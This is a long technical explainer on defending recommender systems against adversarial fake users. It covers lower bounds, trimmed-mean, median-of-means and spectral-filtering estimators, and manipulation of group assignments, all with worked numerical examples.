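If there are many more items than contexts, the system can do better than guessing afresh each time by always showing a user the same item in the same context. A correct guess is then repeated each time the context recurs, which is N/S times. However, very few guesses are correct. With 10 contexts, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, the chance that any user gets the best item in three or more contexts is about 0.1%. The luckiest user therefore almost certainly gets it in at most two, and sees best items in at most about a fifth of their interactions. In general, if the number of users is at most polynomial in A, the luckiest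 user gets the best item in only a constant number of contexts, so reaching n correct recommendations takes on the order of S·n interactions.

Kwon and colleagues make this rigorous with Bernstein's inequality, another bound on sums of random variables. They show that if the system interacts with each user n · min(S,A)^(1−β) times, the probability that any user in the random system sees best items more than n times is at most 1/L². The small constant β lowers the exponent because the bound must cover the user who sees best items most often, as well as the average user.

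The proof is again by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could find a good policy in half that number of interactions. It could follow the policy for the other half and would soon show some user more than n best items. This almost never happens in the random system, so an experimenter who knows the labels could watch for it and tell the two systems apart with a probability of about 5/6. But until the event occurs, the data from the two systems are practically the same, so the event must be about equally rare in both.

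### The theorem and its conditions

The result is Theorem 4.1 of Kwon and colleagues. Let α be below 1/3, let β be any positive constant, and let the number of users be at most polynomial in S, A and 1/ε. Then there are systems with corrupted share α in which no algorithm that uses a number of interactions per user of order

min(S,A)^(1−β) · α²/ε²

returns an ε-optimal policy with probability above 2/3. The paper's abstract gives the limit as min(S,A) · α²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The defences in the same paper need α where the limit has α².

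Several conditions come with it:

- All contexts are equally frequent. If a few contexts account for most visits, a system can manage with less.
- The accuracy ε is far below α. The proof requires ε to be at most 0.01 · α/(log L)^(3/2).
- The table is large. The number of contexts has to exceed (log L)^(2/β), which for 10,000 users and β = 1/2 is about 7,200.
- The limit is for the worst case. In the systems that the proof constructs, the best item in every context is ahead of all the others by only ε.

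The last condition matters most in practice, because many tables are easier. In the synthetic experiments of Kwon and colleagues, the best item led by about 0.3 in every context and 20% of users were adversarial. That gap is larger than α/(1−α), which is 0.25, so no attack of that size can hide it, even with one interaction per user. The theorem therefore limits what a designer can guarantee for an unknown table, but a particular system may learn faster.

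Kwon and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that sharing can reduce the number of interactions per user by a factor of at most max(S,A)/α², compared with a possible factor of L without adversarial users. In the running example, this limit is 1,000, whether the system has 10,000 users or a million. With fewer than about 1,000 users, ordinary sampling requires SA/(Lε²) interactions per user, which is more than the theorem's minimum, so the shortage of users is the bigger problem.

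### Why exponentially many users escape the limit

The theorem fails if there are enough users to try every policy. There are Aˢ ways to assign an item to each context. A system with far more users than that can split them at random into Aˢ groups and have each group follow a different policy throughout. It can then compare the groups' average rewards without estimating individual table entries. According to Kwon and colleagues, this takes on the order of 1/ε² interactions per user, regardless of S and A.

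The proof fails at the step about the luckiest user. With this many groups, one group follows the best policy from the start, so every user in it sees the best item every time. Adversarial users in that group can hide the policy's advantage for only about α²/ε² interactions, so the factor min(S,A) disappears.

No real system has enough users to try every policy. The running example has only ten contexts and ten items, which already allows 10¹⁰ policies. With 100 users per group, the system would need a trillion accounts, more than a hundred times the world's population. Trying every policy would also save no data here, since it takes 1/ε² = 400 interactions per user and the theorem's formula gives a lower figure for a table of this size. It needs fewer interactions per user than the formula only when the table is larger. With 1,000 contexts and 1,000 items, the formula gives 4,000 interactions,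 ten times as many, but there are then 10³⁰⁰⁰ policies to try.

### The limit in the running example

With ten contexts, ten items, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives

N ≈ 10 × 0.01/0.0025 = 40.

The 40 interactions needed from each user are ten times as many as when pooling with only honest users, and a thousandth of what a user learning alone would need. At twenty recommendations a day, a user supplies them in two days. The number needed grows with the square of α/ε, so it rises quickly when greater accuracy is required.

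| Corrupted share α | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 63 | 250 |
| 10% | 40 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 160 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

(The first entry is empty because ε is not below α there.)

These figures show only the order of magnitude, and the theorem does not prove any of them. For 10,000 users and α = 0.1, the proof requires ε to be below about 0.000036, more than a thousand times smaller than 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the bound on n in Lemma 4.2 is 0.004, less than one interaction. The table is also too small for the argument about lucky guesses. If the system assigns each of the 10,000 users a random item in each of the ten contexts, one or two users will have the best item in six or more contexts. Random guessing therefore works better here than the theorem allows for, so the full factor of ten is uncertain.

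The part of the formula without min(S,A) is easier to check. For a single context with α = 0.1 and two items whose honest click rates are 0.525 and 0.475, the total-variation distance can be calculated exactly for any number of interactions. Adversarial users can completely hide which item is better, even from a system with infinitely many users, when each user has up to eight interactions, but not when each has nine. The formula α²/ε² gives four, so in this case it underestimates the true requirement by about half.

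## Few contexts: one item per user and a trimmed mean

The first defence that Kwon and colleagues propose is for a system with a single context. It has five steps:

1. Divide the users at random into A groups, one for each item.
2. Whenever a user arrives, show them their group's item and no other.
3. Once every user has had N interactions, average each user's rewards.
4. In each group, take the trimmed mean of the users' averages as the estimate for that group's item.
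5. Recommend the item with the highest estimate to everyone.

A trimmed mean is the average of the values that remain after discarding the k smallest and the k largest. Suppose a group has ten users. Nine are honest and have average rewards of 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47, 0.55, 0.51, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.46, with a mean of 0.501. The tenth is adversarial and has an average of 1.00, which raises the group's plain mean to 0.551. Discarding one value at each end removes the 1.00 and the 0.46, and the remaining eight values have a mean of 0.506.

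The system always discards the highest and lowest values, so here it discards an honest user's value along with the false one. If the adversarial user reported 1,000 instead of 1.00, the trimmed mean would still be 0.506, while the plain mean would be about 100. A less conspicuous report would not do more damage, because the trimmed mean stays between 0.495 and 0.506 whatever the tenth user reports.

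### Why each user's rewards are averaged first

Trimming individual clicks would not help, because every report is a 0 or a 1 and a false click looks like any other. Suppose honest users click on an item half the time and 10% of users always click. The overall click rate is then 55%. Discarding the lowest and highest tenths of the reports removes as many clicks as non-clicks and raises the click rate to 56%, further from the honest rate of 50%.

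Averaging within each user first makes the false users stand out. After 40 interactions, an honest user's click rate is typically within 0.08 of one half, so the users who always click are at the top of the group, where trimming removes them. In a large group, the trimmed mean is 0.517. The error of 0.017 remains because trimming also removes the lowest honest users without removing any honest users at the top to balance them. With more interactions per user, the honest averages move closer together and this error shrinks.

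Averaging also means that each user contributes only one value to their group, even if they send a thousand reports or a single rating of a million.

Each user sees only one item so that all N of that user's interactions go into one average. If a user saw each of ten items four times instead of one item 40 times, the average for each item would have about three times the spread, and the system would need 400 interactions per user for the same precision. In a related system, described in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022), every participant tries every item still in contention, so the number of interactions each participant needs grows with the number of items.

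### How many interactions and users the procedure needs

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, studied how well a version of the trimmed mean works when an adversary can change a share α of n values. If the honest values have standard deviation σ, the error is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of order

σ · (√α + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

The second term is ordinary sampling error. It falls below the first once n exceeds log(1/δ)/α, and after that a larger group hardly helps.

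In the procedure above, the values are the users' averages, whose standard deviation is at most 1/√N. The error is therefore of order √(α/N), and it is at most ε when

N ≈ α/ε².

This is Proposition 3.1 of Kwon and colleagues. If α is below 1/3 and there are at least about A·log(A)/α users, then all A estimates are within ε of the true means with probability at least 9/10. The factor log A is needed because all the estimates must be right at the same time, so each can fail with probability at most about 0.1/A.

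With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and ten items, the formulas give N = 40 interactions per user and 230 users, or 23 per group. As before, these figures leave out constants. For example, if the estimate for the best item is too low by ε and the estimate for another is too high by ε, the system can choose an item that is worse by 2ε. Keeping the loss below 0.05 therefore requires estimates within 0.025, which quadruples N to 160.

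The number of items affects only how many users the system needs. With 1,000 items, N is still 40, but the system needs about 69,000 users.

No estimator can improve on the error term σ√α if it relies only on a bound on the variance, even though only a share α of the values is false. Suppose honest users never buy item X, while one showing in 400 of item Y leads to a purchase worth 20. The mean rewards are 0 and 0.05, and both variances are below 1. After 40 interactions, 9.5% of the honest users in Y's group have bought something. If 10% of users are adversarial, they can hide this difference completely by imitating buyers of X or by diluting the buyers of Y. A better rate is possible for clicks, because so few clicks cannot carry so much of the value.

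The guarantee for α = 0.1 comes from the median-of-means, not from Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator. Their estimator uses half of the values to set a lower and an upper cut-off, then moves any value in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer one. To be safe, it places the cut-offs so that a share of at least 8α of the values lies beyond each. At α = 0.1 that would be at least 80% at each end, which is impossible. Kwon and colleagues therefore rely on this estimator only for α below 1/16, and use the median-of-means for larger α.

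Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, have since proved a guarantee of the same order for the ordinary trimmed mean. It covers any α below 1/2, provided the group is large enough. The method discards about αn + log(4/δ) values at each end, which is 106 for a group of 1,000 users with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. A group of 23 is too small for the guarantee to apply, so 230 users is better read as a lower limit than as a target.

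### Several contexts

With S contexts, the system runs the procedure separately in each. A user gets a new random item for every context, for instance item 3 for one search keyword and item 8 for another, and sees that item whenever they return to the same context. Each context needs about α/ε² interactions per user. If all contexts are equally frequent, the total is

N ≈ S · α/ε².

In the running example this comes to 400 recommendations, or 20 days at 20 a day. Sharing reduces N by a factor of A/α compared with learning alone, which is 100 here. All 10,000 users take part in every context, so each of the 100 combinations of context and item has a group of about 1,000 users.

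This arrangement also protects against false contexts. Even if all 1,000 false accounts always claim the same context, each contributes only one average to it, so they make up about a tenth of each group.

The cost grows in proportion to S, however. With 1,000 contexts, N is 40,000, so the procedure is practical only when contexts are few.

### The median and the median-of-means

The median is a trimmed mean that discards everything except the middle one or two values. The operator can use it without knowing α. But the median of a skewed distribution differs from the mean, and the system needs the mean.

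*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares the median with the trimmed mean when many computers train one model and some of them send false results. Here, each computer corresponds to a user and its data points to that user's interactions. The median's error bound has an additional term of order 1/N, because averages of few observations can still be skewed. The trimmed mean avoids this term, but it requires an upper bound on α and rewards with lighter tails. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, 5% of the 40 computers trained on false labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

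The median-of-means is a compromise. It divides the values at random into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Averaging reduces the skew, and an adversarial user can spoil only their own block. More than half of the blocks must be free of adversarial users, so a group of n users needs more than 2αn blocks to be safe. With 1,000 users and α = 0.1, that means more than 200 blocks, for example 250 blocks of four users. From α = 0.25 upwards, each block can contain only one user, so the method is the same as the plain median.

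De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that the median-of-means estimator has error of order σ√α for α up to 0.4, which is the best possible order when only the variance is bounded. For values with light tails, they find it less accurate than the trimmed mean. Its error is then of order σα^(2/3), while the trimmed mean's is of order σα√log(1/α). At α = 0.01, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.046σ and 0.021σ respectively.

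The following table shows what each estimator returns for very large groups with 40 interactions per user. In the first case, 10% of users are adversarial and always click. In the other two, all users are honest. The trimmed mean discards 10% of the values at each end, and the median-of-means uses blocks of four.

| Estimator | Honest click rate 50%, with attack | Honest click rate 1.5%, no attack | Honest click rate 0.5%, no attack |
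|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 55% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.7% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Median | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Median-of-means | about 53% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The median does best when honest users click half the time, because their averages are then symmetric. At low click rates it fails even without an attack, because more than half of the users never click on either item. Both medians are then 0, although one item gets three times as many clicks. The median-of-means avoids this because a block of four users has 160 interactions. But under attack, one adversarial user spoils the data of the three honest users in the same block.

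The trimmed mean is therefore the best default for clicks when the operator has an upper bound on α. Without such a bound, the median is preferable if each user has enough interactions for the averages to be roughly symmetric. The median-of-means suits skewed rewards, such as purchases, when α is well below a quarter and the operator wants to keep the guarantee for heavy tails.

### Small groups and manipulated assignments

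Random division gives some groups a larger share of adversarial users than others. If 230 users, 23 of them adversarial, are divided at random into ten groups of 23, there is about a one in two chance that at least one group contains five or more adversarial users, which is over a fifth of the group. In nearly nine out of ten divisions, some group contains more than three, so discarding three values at each end may not remove them all. One adversarial user beyond the number discarded shifts the estimate by only a few hundredths if the values are clicks, but can shift it by any amount if they are unbounded ratings.

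Larger groups make this much less likely. With 10,000 users, each group of 1,000 has about 100 adversarial users, and the chance that any of the ten groups has more than 130 is below 1%. An operator could so plan for up to 13% of each group being adversarial and discard the 136 highest and 136 lowest values.

Kwon and colleagues also observed the effect of having too few users when they simulated their complete procedure with 20 contexts, ten items and 50 interactions per user. Adding users improved the policy only up to a threshold of order SA/α. Beyond that, only more interactions per user helped. They suggest treating max(SA/L, α) as the effective corrupted share when there are few users.

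The calculation for large groups assumes that false accounts land in groups at random. If the system assigns groups from account numbers by a rule that an attacker can work out, the attacker can open only accounts that fall into a chosen group. All 1,000 false accounts could then outnumber the 900 honest users in one group, and no estimator could recover the item's true mean. Srivatsa and Liu describe a similar weakness in peer-to-peer networks, where a fixed rule determines each participant's identifier and the location of stored data, which malicious participants can exploit.

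Drawing the groups at random solves only part of the problem, because users can see which item they get. An attacker can open an account, look at the item and abandon the account if it is the wrong one. With ten items, one account in ten gets the item the attacker wants. To get 137 accounts in that group, one more than the system discards at each end, the attacker has to open about 1,370. The abandoned accounts never reach N interactions, so a rule that excludes inactive accounts removes them from the data but keeps the accounts the attacker has concentrated in one group.

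In peer-to-peer networks, this is called a join-leave attack. *Commensal Cuckoo* assumes an attacker who can see the state of the whole system before choosing which false participants leave and rejoin. According to *OverChain* (2022), placing newcomers at random does not stop such an attacker, so networks usually also move some existing members. Under one scheme, the cuckoo rule, a newcomer joins a random group, and k random members of that group move to random groups.

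*Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics* (2026) shows that the cuckoo rule is good at keeping an honest majority in every group, but that an attacker can still gather n/(2kg) chosen participants in one of g groups. For 10,000 users, ten groups and k = 3, that is 167 accounts, more than the 136 values the system would discard at each end. This is only a rough figure, because the result is for large networks. The rule would also disrupt a recommender, because every user who changes groups has to start again with a new item.

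It is simpler to close the list of participating accounts before drawing the groups. Accounts opened later do not contribute feedback until the next draw, which is about two days away in the example with one context. The attacker's accounts are then spread at random over the groups, and the attacker cannot abandon those with the wrong item and replace them with new ones before the next draw. The attacker can still raise α by opening more accounts before the list closes, so the protection also depends on how hard it is to create a false identity.

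## Many contexts: estimating all mean rewards together

Suppose a system has 1,000 contexts and only five items, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 as before. The trimmed mean needs 40,000 interactions per user, or five and a half years at 20 recommendations a day. Kwon and colleagues' second defence, meant for this case, needs about 200 interactions per user, or ten days. It treats everything a user did, in all contexts, as a single data point.

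### Why trimming one context at a time fails

After 200 interactions, about 82% of honest users have never been in a given context, 16% have been there once and 2% more than once. The trimmed mean relies on each user's average, but here nine out of ten averages are based on a single click or non-click. This is effectively the case of one interaction per user, where adversarial users can hide a gap of 0.11 from any method.

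False contexts also become more effective, because most honest users have nothing to report for a given context. If all adversarial users claim the same context, they supply 38% of the averages for it.

However, a user's record still provides evidence when added up across contexts. After 200 random recommendations, each user has seen each of the five items about 40 times, mostly in different contexts. Suppose honest users click on item 3 half the time, and an adversarial user always clicks on it. Clicking 40 times out of 40 is suspicious even though no single click is, since an honest user typically clicks between 17 and 23 times. But the system does not know which entries to add up, since the attackers could promote item 3 in half of the contexts and item 4 in the rest.

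### How small errors add up

We can write the table of mean rewards as one vector, a list of d = SA numbers, where d is 5,000 here. The distance between an estimate and the truth is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. An error of δ in every entry therefore gives a distance of δ√d, or about 71δ.

A simplified example shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose each entry of an honest user's vector is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. The 10% of users who are adversarial report +1 in every entry. As with single clicks, discarding the highest and lowest tenths of the values in each entry increases the error, here from 0.1 to 0.125. Over 5,000 entries, this puts the estimate at a distance of 8.8 from the true mean.

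Adding up each user's entries makes the attack obvious. An honest user's total has a standard deviation of 71, while an adversarial user's total is 5,000.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that most natural ways of extending the median to vectors of length d have an error that grows with √d. These include the median of each entry and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tukey's median, which is defined using the data's projections onto every direction, avoids this problem, but it is NP-hard to compute and therefore impractical for long vectors. Efficient methods whose error does not grow with d have existed only since about 2016.

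### One vector per user

To use such a method, Kwon and colleagues show every user a random item at each visit. After N interactions, they turn the record of user i into the vector

μ̂ᵢ = (SA/N) · Σ r · e(s,a).

The sum runs over the user's interactions, r is the reward, and e(s,a) is a vector with a 1 in the entry for context s and item a and zeros elsewhere. The system writes each reward into its place in the table and multiplies it by SA/N, which is 25 in the example. A user who clicked 100 times in 200 interactions gets about 100 entries of 25 and 4,900 zeros. A zero can mean that the user saw the item but did not click on it, or never saw it.

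Such a vector is a very poor estimate of the table, but it is correct on average. If all contexts are equally frequent, each interaction falls on a given entry with probability 1/5,000, so an honest user sees that combination of context and item 0.04 times on average. Since 0.04 × 25 = 1, the mean of the entry is exactly μ(s,a).

The estimator also needs a limit on how much honest vectors vary. The covariance matrix describes this variation, and from it one can calculate the variance along any direction, that is, for any weighted sum of the entries whose squared weights add up to 1. With N = 1, the vector is SA · r · e(s,a), with a single non-zero entry. If v is a direction, the average square of the vector's component along v is

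(SA)² · (1/SA) · Σ v(s,a)² · E[r²] ≤ SA,

because the squared weights add up to 1 and E[r²] is at most 1 for clicks. (For other rewards that the model allows, it can be as high as 2, which doubles the limit.) Averaging N independent interactions divides the variance by N. The covariance is therefore at most SA/N times the identity matrix, which means that the variance is at most SA/N along every direction. In the example this is 25, a standard deviation of 5.

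If honest users click half the time, their vectors lie about 250 away from μ, because small deviations in 5,000 entries add up. A rule that discards distant vectors must therefore keep vectors at that distance. Adversarial users could then all place their vectors 250 away in the same direction and move the average by 25. But honest vectors typically deviate by no more than about 5 along that direction, so the false vectors stand out. If the adversarial users scattered their vectors in random directions, they would be harder to find, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel. As Diakonikolas and Kane point out, an estimator needs to remove only the false data that matters for the mean.

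### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

The method they describe for this is called filtering, or spectral filtering because it uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. One version works as follows:

1. Give every user the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the users' vectors.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
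4. If the variance along it is not much larger than honest users could produce, return the weighted mean.
5. Otherwise, measure each user's distance from the mean along this direction. Reduce the users' weights by fractions proportional to the squares of these distances, so that the farthest user's weight becomes zero. Then go back to step 2.

This works because adversarial users cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. Let D be the distance between the mean of the honest vectors and the mean of the false ones. Along the line connecting the two means, the variance of all the data is

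(1−α) · honest variance + α · false variance + α(1−α) · D².

None of the three terms can be negative, so the adversarial users cannot cancel the last one. They shift the overall mean by αD, so a shift of δ adds (1−α)δ²/α to the variance, or 9δ² when α = 0.1. If honest users have a variance of at most σ², a shift much larger than σ√α makes the variance too large to come from honest users alone. This holds along every direction, so the limit applies to the whole vector and does not grow with d. In the example, σ√α is 1.6. The attack that moves the average by 25 would increase the variance along its direction from at most 25 to more than 5,600.

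In a small example with two entries and 400 users, 360 users are honest, with 90 at each of the points (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). Their mean is (0,0), and their variance is 1 in every direction. The other 40 users are adversarial and all report (3,3), which moves the overall mean to (0.3,0.3). This raises the variance to 1.71 in each entry and to 2.52 along the diagonal from (0,0) to (3,3). If the filter's variance threshold is 2, it acts along the diagonal.

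| Reported vector | Users | Squared distance from the mean along the diagonal | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| (1,−1) or (−1,1) | 180 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| (−1,−1) | 90 | 3.38 | 0.77 |
| (3,3), adversarial | 40 | 14.58 | 0 |

The new weighted mean is (0.045,0.045), and the largest variance is about 1.1, so the filter stops. Trimming the highest and lowest tenth of the values in each entry would have given (0.125,0.125).

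The filter also took weight from honest users, equivalent to 29 of them. This is unavoidable, but each group loses weight in proportion to its contribution to the variance, so adversarial users always lose more in total if the filter acts only when they account for more than half of the variance. Since adversarial users start with a share α of the weight, honest users cannot lose more than α before the filter stops.

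The filter would have missed a milder attack. If the adversarial users had reported (2,2), the largest variance would have been 1.62, and the filter would have returned the plain mean of (0.2,0.2). The filter limits the bias to about σ√α but does not remove it.

### The guarantee for the whole table

The guarantee of Kwon and colleagues uses a theorem from *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018). If honest vectors with d entries have variance at most σ² in every direction, and α is below 1/3, that paper's algorithm needs about d·log(d)/α vectors to estimate the true mean to within order σ√α, with probability at least 9/10. This error matches the trimmed mean's for a single number and is again the best possible, up to a constant factor, when only the variance is bounded.

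Cheng and colleagues use a different algorithm from the filter described above. It takes the median of each entry as a first guess at the mean, then looks for weights that make the variance around the guess small in every direction without giving any user much more than an equal share. If it finds such weights, the weighted mean is a good estimate. If there are none, the guess is too far from the true mean, and the same calculation shows which way to move it. Each move reduces the distance to the true mean by at least a quarter, so the number of moves grows only like log d.

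For L users, the running time is of order Ld/α⁶, up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly proportional to the amount of data if α is fixed, but at α = 0.1 the factor 1/α⁶ is a million. With 430,000 users and 5,000 entries per vector, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Cheng and colleagues put the running time of an earlier filter at no less than order L²d in the worst case, which is about 9 × 10¹⁴, so the newer algorithm has no clear advantage at this size. Both figures also ignore that the vectors are mostly zeros. The users have only 86 million interactions in total, and a filter can search for the direction of greatest variance without processing the zeros.

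Setting d = SA and σ = √(SA/N) gives Proposition 3.3 of Kwon and colleagues. With at least about SA·log(SA)/α users, the distance between the estimated table and the true one is at most of order

√(α · SA/N).

The system then recommends the item with the highest estimate in each context. As with the trimmed mean, a wrong choice costs at most the sum of the estimation errors for the best item and the chosen one. The average loss over S contexts is therefore at most the average error for the best items plus the average error for the chosen items. An average of S numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares (a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Each of the two averages is thus at most ‖μ̂ − μ‖/√S, where ‖μ̂ − μ‖ is the distance between the two tables. This gives

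V* − V(π̂) ≤ (2/√S) · ‖μ̂ − μ‖,

where π̂ is the resulting policy. With the bound from the proposition, the loss is of order √(αA/N). The number of contexts cancels out. More contexts make each user's vector noisier, but they also spread the total error over more contexts. Solving for N gives

N ≈ αA/ε².

| Method | Interactions per user | At 20 a day | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user alone | SA/ε² = 2,000,000 | 274 years | 1 |
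| Trimmed mean in every context | αS/ε² = 40,000 | 5.5 years | about 430 |
| Whole table together | αA/ε² = 200 | 10 days | about 430,000 |

Sharing now reduces N by a factor of S/α, or 10,000, but this requires many more users. Estimating the whole table together needs fewer interactions per user than the trimmed mean only when there are more contexts than items, so it does not help in the running example, which has ten contexts and ten items.

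As before, the figures leave out constants. Including the factor of 2 in the bound on the loss again quadruples N, here to 800. The theorem has a further constant, which Cheng and colleagues do not specify. Estimators that use more information about the rewards than their variance can also depend more favourably on α.

### Performance with too few users

A new service may have 1,000 contexts long before it has 430,000 users. Even without an attack, sampling error can make the average of L honest vectors differ from the true table by up to about √(SA/N) · √(SA/L). With N = 200, this error is 0.5 for 430,000 users, below the 1.6 that adversarial users can cause. The two errors are equal at 50,000 users, and at 5,000 users the sampling error is 5.

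The filter itself can also fail when data is scarce. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared estimators on synthetic vectors with 500 entries each, 10% of them corrupted. The honest vectors followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. The estimators included quantum entropy scoring, a relative of the filter that judges each vector by all directions of high variance instead of only the direction of greatest variance.

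| Estimator | Error with 500 vectors | Error with 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

With the usual threshold, both methods did far worse than no defence at all. The threshold was about 1.7, but when there are as many vectors as entries, honest data alone show a variance of about 4 along some direction, purely by chance. The filter therefore kept removing vectors until only a few were left. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

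(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²,

where n is the number of vectors. This is about 6 for n = d = 500. With the new threshold, both methods came close to the error of the honest vectors' own mean, about 1.05 with 500 vectors and 1.67 with 200. When the false vectors formed a tight cluster at the same distance from the mean as the honest ones, the median and the trimmed mean of each entry did considerably worse than the corrected filter, even with plenty of data.

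The filter did worse on real data. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences that use the word "field" for a piece of land and used four language models to turn each use into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. They then replaced some of these vectors with vectors for uses of "field" that mean a subject of study. The filter failed badly even with the corrected threshold, which requires a known covariance, because the true covariance was unknown. Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the mean of the uncorrupted vectors for all four models, but only with an additional rule that stopped it once it had removed twice the assumed share of corrupted vectors.

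A recommender has the advantage of knowing that the variance for clicks is at most SA/N. But the variance differs between entries, because popular items receive more clicks, and vectors of zeros and occasional 25s are far from normally distributed. The stopping rule is a sensible precaution for such data too, because it limits the damage when the threshold is wrong.

For rewards such as purchases, an operator may not know the variance either. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, developed RandEigen, a filter that does not require it. The filter checks whether the greatest variance has stopped changing from round to round, rather than comparing it with a fixed threshold. It also finds the direction of greatest variance with a fast randomised method. They built it for training neural networks with many participants, some of whom may be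 malicious, who each send a vector of proposed changes to the network.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, RandEigen countered ten known attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. It ran about 15 times faster than the earlier filter for vectors with 1,000 entries and more than 300 times faster for those with over 8,000. Their proof covers only corrupted shares below 1/12, so it doesn't cover α = 0.1, although RandEigen still worked in tests with 20% corruption. For any fixed α, the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues had already achieved near-optimal error in time almost proportional to the size of the data, although Lee and colleagues present RandEigen as the first method to do so.

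### No guarantee for a single context

The theorem limits the total error but not where it falls. In the example, the total can be about 1.6, which would exceed the whole range of possible click rates if it all fell on one entry. Errors of 0.25 in each of two items' entries are enough to reverse a gap of 0.5 between them, and a total error of 1.6 allows this in 20 contexts. The average loss over all 1,000 contexts is then 0.01, but users in those 20 contexts lose half a click per recommendation.

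An attacker can exploit this with few accounts and almost no false clicks. Suppose honest users click on every item half the time, and 1% of the 430,000 users, or 4,300 accounts, want to promote one item in one context. Each account claims to be in that context until the system shows it the item, which takes five visits on average, and then clicks on the item once. In all other interactions it behaves like an honest user. Each of these clicks adds 25 to the item's entry in that account's vector, so the entry's average across all accounts rises from 0.5 to about 0.75. Its variance rises from 12 to 18, still below the 25 that the filter has to tolerate.

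The attack is so effective because the vectors divide by the expected number of views instead of the actual number. When a context appears more often than expected, its items seem to get more clicks. This attack increases visits to the context by about a quarter, so an operator who monitors how often each context appears could notice it.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator's guarantee covers only the overall distance, and therefore only the policy's average performance. The system also cannot safely treat a low estimate for an item in a particular context as a reason to stop showing it there. If accuracy in one context matters, the operator can use the trimmed mean for it, but must then wait until each user has visited that context about 40 times.

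## Unevenly frequent contexts and the complete procedure

The data requirements of the two defences, αS/ε² for trimmed means and αA/ε² for estimating the whole table, apply when all contexts are equally frequent. On many sites, a few search keywords account for a large part of the visits. Kwon and colleagues combine both estimators in one procedure that needs less data when some contexts are much more frequent than others.

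### Why a few popular contexts make learning easier

Suppose the system uses trimmed means in every context. After N interactions, a typical user has been in context s about ν(s)N times, so the error of the estimates there is of order √(α/(ν(s)N)). This is large for a rare context, but the context also counts for little in the average loss. Multiplying the error by ν(s) gives √(αν(s)/N), and adding up all contexts gives a loss of order

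√(α/N) · Σ_s √ν(s).

The sum is largest, at √S, when all contexts are equally frequent. In the running example, which has ten equally frequent contexts, it is 3.16. If one context had 90% of the visits and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would be 1.90. The data needed grow with the square of the sum, so N would fall from 400 to 144.

The same sum appears when there are no adversarial users. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that when contexts arrive at random, the average loss after T interactions is of order √(A/T) · Σ√ν(s), and that no algorithm does better in the worst case. An experimenter who can choose the context of each interaction should sample in proportion to ν(s)^(2/3), which moves some samples from popular contexts to rare ones and can reduce the loss by a factor of up to order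 S^(1/4). A recommender that answers searches cannot choose the context, because its users decide what to type.

### Algorithm 1: estimating how frequent each context is

The combined procedure treats frequent and rare contexts differently, so it has to tell them apart, and simply counting visits is risky. With 100 contexts, ten items and α = 0.1, the false accounts can spread their visits evenly over ten contexts that honest users rarely enter. Each of these then appears in at least 1% of the records, and any context with an honest share below about 1.1% can drop out of the ten most frequent. In this way, the attackers can put up to about α/(1−α) of the honest visits in the wrong group, which is more than the accuracy ε that the operator wants.

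Kwon and colleagues therefore start with a phase of T₀ steps that only records contexts. The system may show any item during this phase. Their Algorithm 1 then works as follows:

1. For each context, compute σ_s², its share of all recorded visits. For contexts that hardly appear, use a small minimum value of order log(S)/T₀ instead.
2. For each user, compute the share of their visits that fell in each context, and divide each share by σ_s.
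3. Apply the robust mean estimator for vectors to these lists, one list per user.
4. Multiply each entry of the result by σ_s to get the estimated frequency ν̂(s).

Step 2 divides by σ_s because visit shares fluctuate more in popular contexts. An honest user's share of visits to context s has a variance of about ν(s)/N. The estimator applies the same variance limit in every direction, so without rescaling, a limit high enough for popular contexts would also allow abnormally large fluctuations in rare ones. Since σ_s is about √ν(s), the division brings all the variances to about 1/N. The distance between the estimated and the true rescaled vector is then of order √(α/N).

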